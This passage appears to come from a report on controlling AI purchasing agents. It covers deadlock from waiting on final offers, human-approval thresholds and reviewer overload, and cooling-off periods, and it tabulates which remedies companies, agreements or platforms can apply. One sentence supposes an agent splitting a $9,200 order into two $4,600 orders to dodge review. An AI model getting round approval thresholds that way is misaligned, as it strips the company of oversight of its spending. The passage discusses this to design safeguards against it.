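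The prototype therefore accepts nothing until every supplier has given a final answer. In the standard run, this let the agent choose an offer of $91.68 per tent over one of $92.24, saving $56 on the order. The agent also quoted rivals' prices during the talks to push suppliers lower. In an earlier version without a competitive rival, it paid $91.88 on average and the full $94 in 3 of 20 runs.

Waiting for every answer could cause a deadlock. Suppose a supplier's agent won't name its final price until all its buyers have given their final answers. The buyer's agent and the supplier's agent would then wait for each other. A deadline for final answers would end the deadlock, as long as suppliers keep their offers open until then.

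#### Approval and cooling off

Human approval can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but only if reviewers can keep up. The MACH prototype required approval above $9,100, which stopped 53% to 64% of the runs in which language models negotiated. For a company with 1,000 orders a day, a 60% rate would mean 600 reviews. At five minutes each, they would take 50 hours, which is more work than six people can do in an eight-hour day.

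Overloaded reviewers may start approving deals by reflex. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. It can also test its reviewers by planting deals they should reject. Raising the review threshold reduces the workload but lets larger mistakes through. The threshold should apply to running totals, since an agent could otherwise avoid review of a $9,200 order by splitting it into two orders of $4,600.

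A cooling-off period gives principals time to cancel after their agents agree. This helps when deals close too fast for anyone to review, but it also lets a buyer back out on finding a lower price. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay 70 for a new bicycle, and the next day another shop sells the same model for 60 or 80, with equal probability. If the price is 60, the buyer cancels and saves 10. The right to cancel is worth 5 to the buyer on average, at the seller's expense. Sellers might respond by raising prices or charging a cancellation fee, and they may have to delay delivery until the period ends.

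### Who can apply each remedy

A company can limit its own agent without anyone's permission, but many remedies need the other side's consent or a platform both sides use. The table largely follows Reid and colleagues' division among the company, the agreement and the shared infrastructure.

| Who acts | Remedies |
|---|---|
| The company running the agent | Its own round limits and random delays, spending ceilings, price bands, fresh authority checks, human approval, a single point of commitment |
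| An agreement between companies | Default outcomes, choice of mediator, shared definitions, cancellation rights, ways to settle disputes |
| The platform | Market-wide circuit breakers, enforced delays, required restatements, waiting periods before deals take effect |

Companies may abandon voluntary limits that put them at a disadvantage. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent that uses a shared resource sparingly will lose out to agents that don't. Limits that carry this disadvantage, like rules against price-fixing, have to come from an agreement or a platform that binds everyone. If two companies' agents meet by email without either, each company has only the remedies in the first row.

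Current protocols enforce only some of these remedies. The MACH prototype used A2A to carry messages and A2CN, a draft standard not yet meant for live use, to structure the negotiation. Software on both sides rejected illegal moves, such as a counter-offer after a deal had closed. The developers added the secret price ceiling, the approval threshold and the rule against early acceptance themselves. IAB Tech Lab's *Negotiation Protocol*, for an agent that sells advertising, goes further by limiting the number of rounds and the size of the concession in each round. Both limits depend on the buyer's tier.

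Payment controls, such as those in Walmart's tools for shoppers' agents, can block an unauthorised payment, but they can't end a negotiation that never reaches the payment stage.
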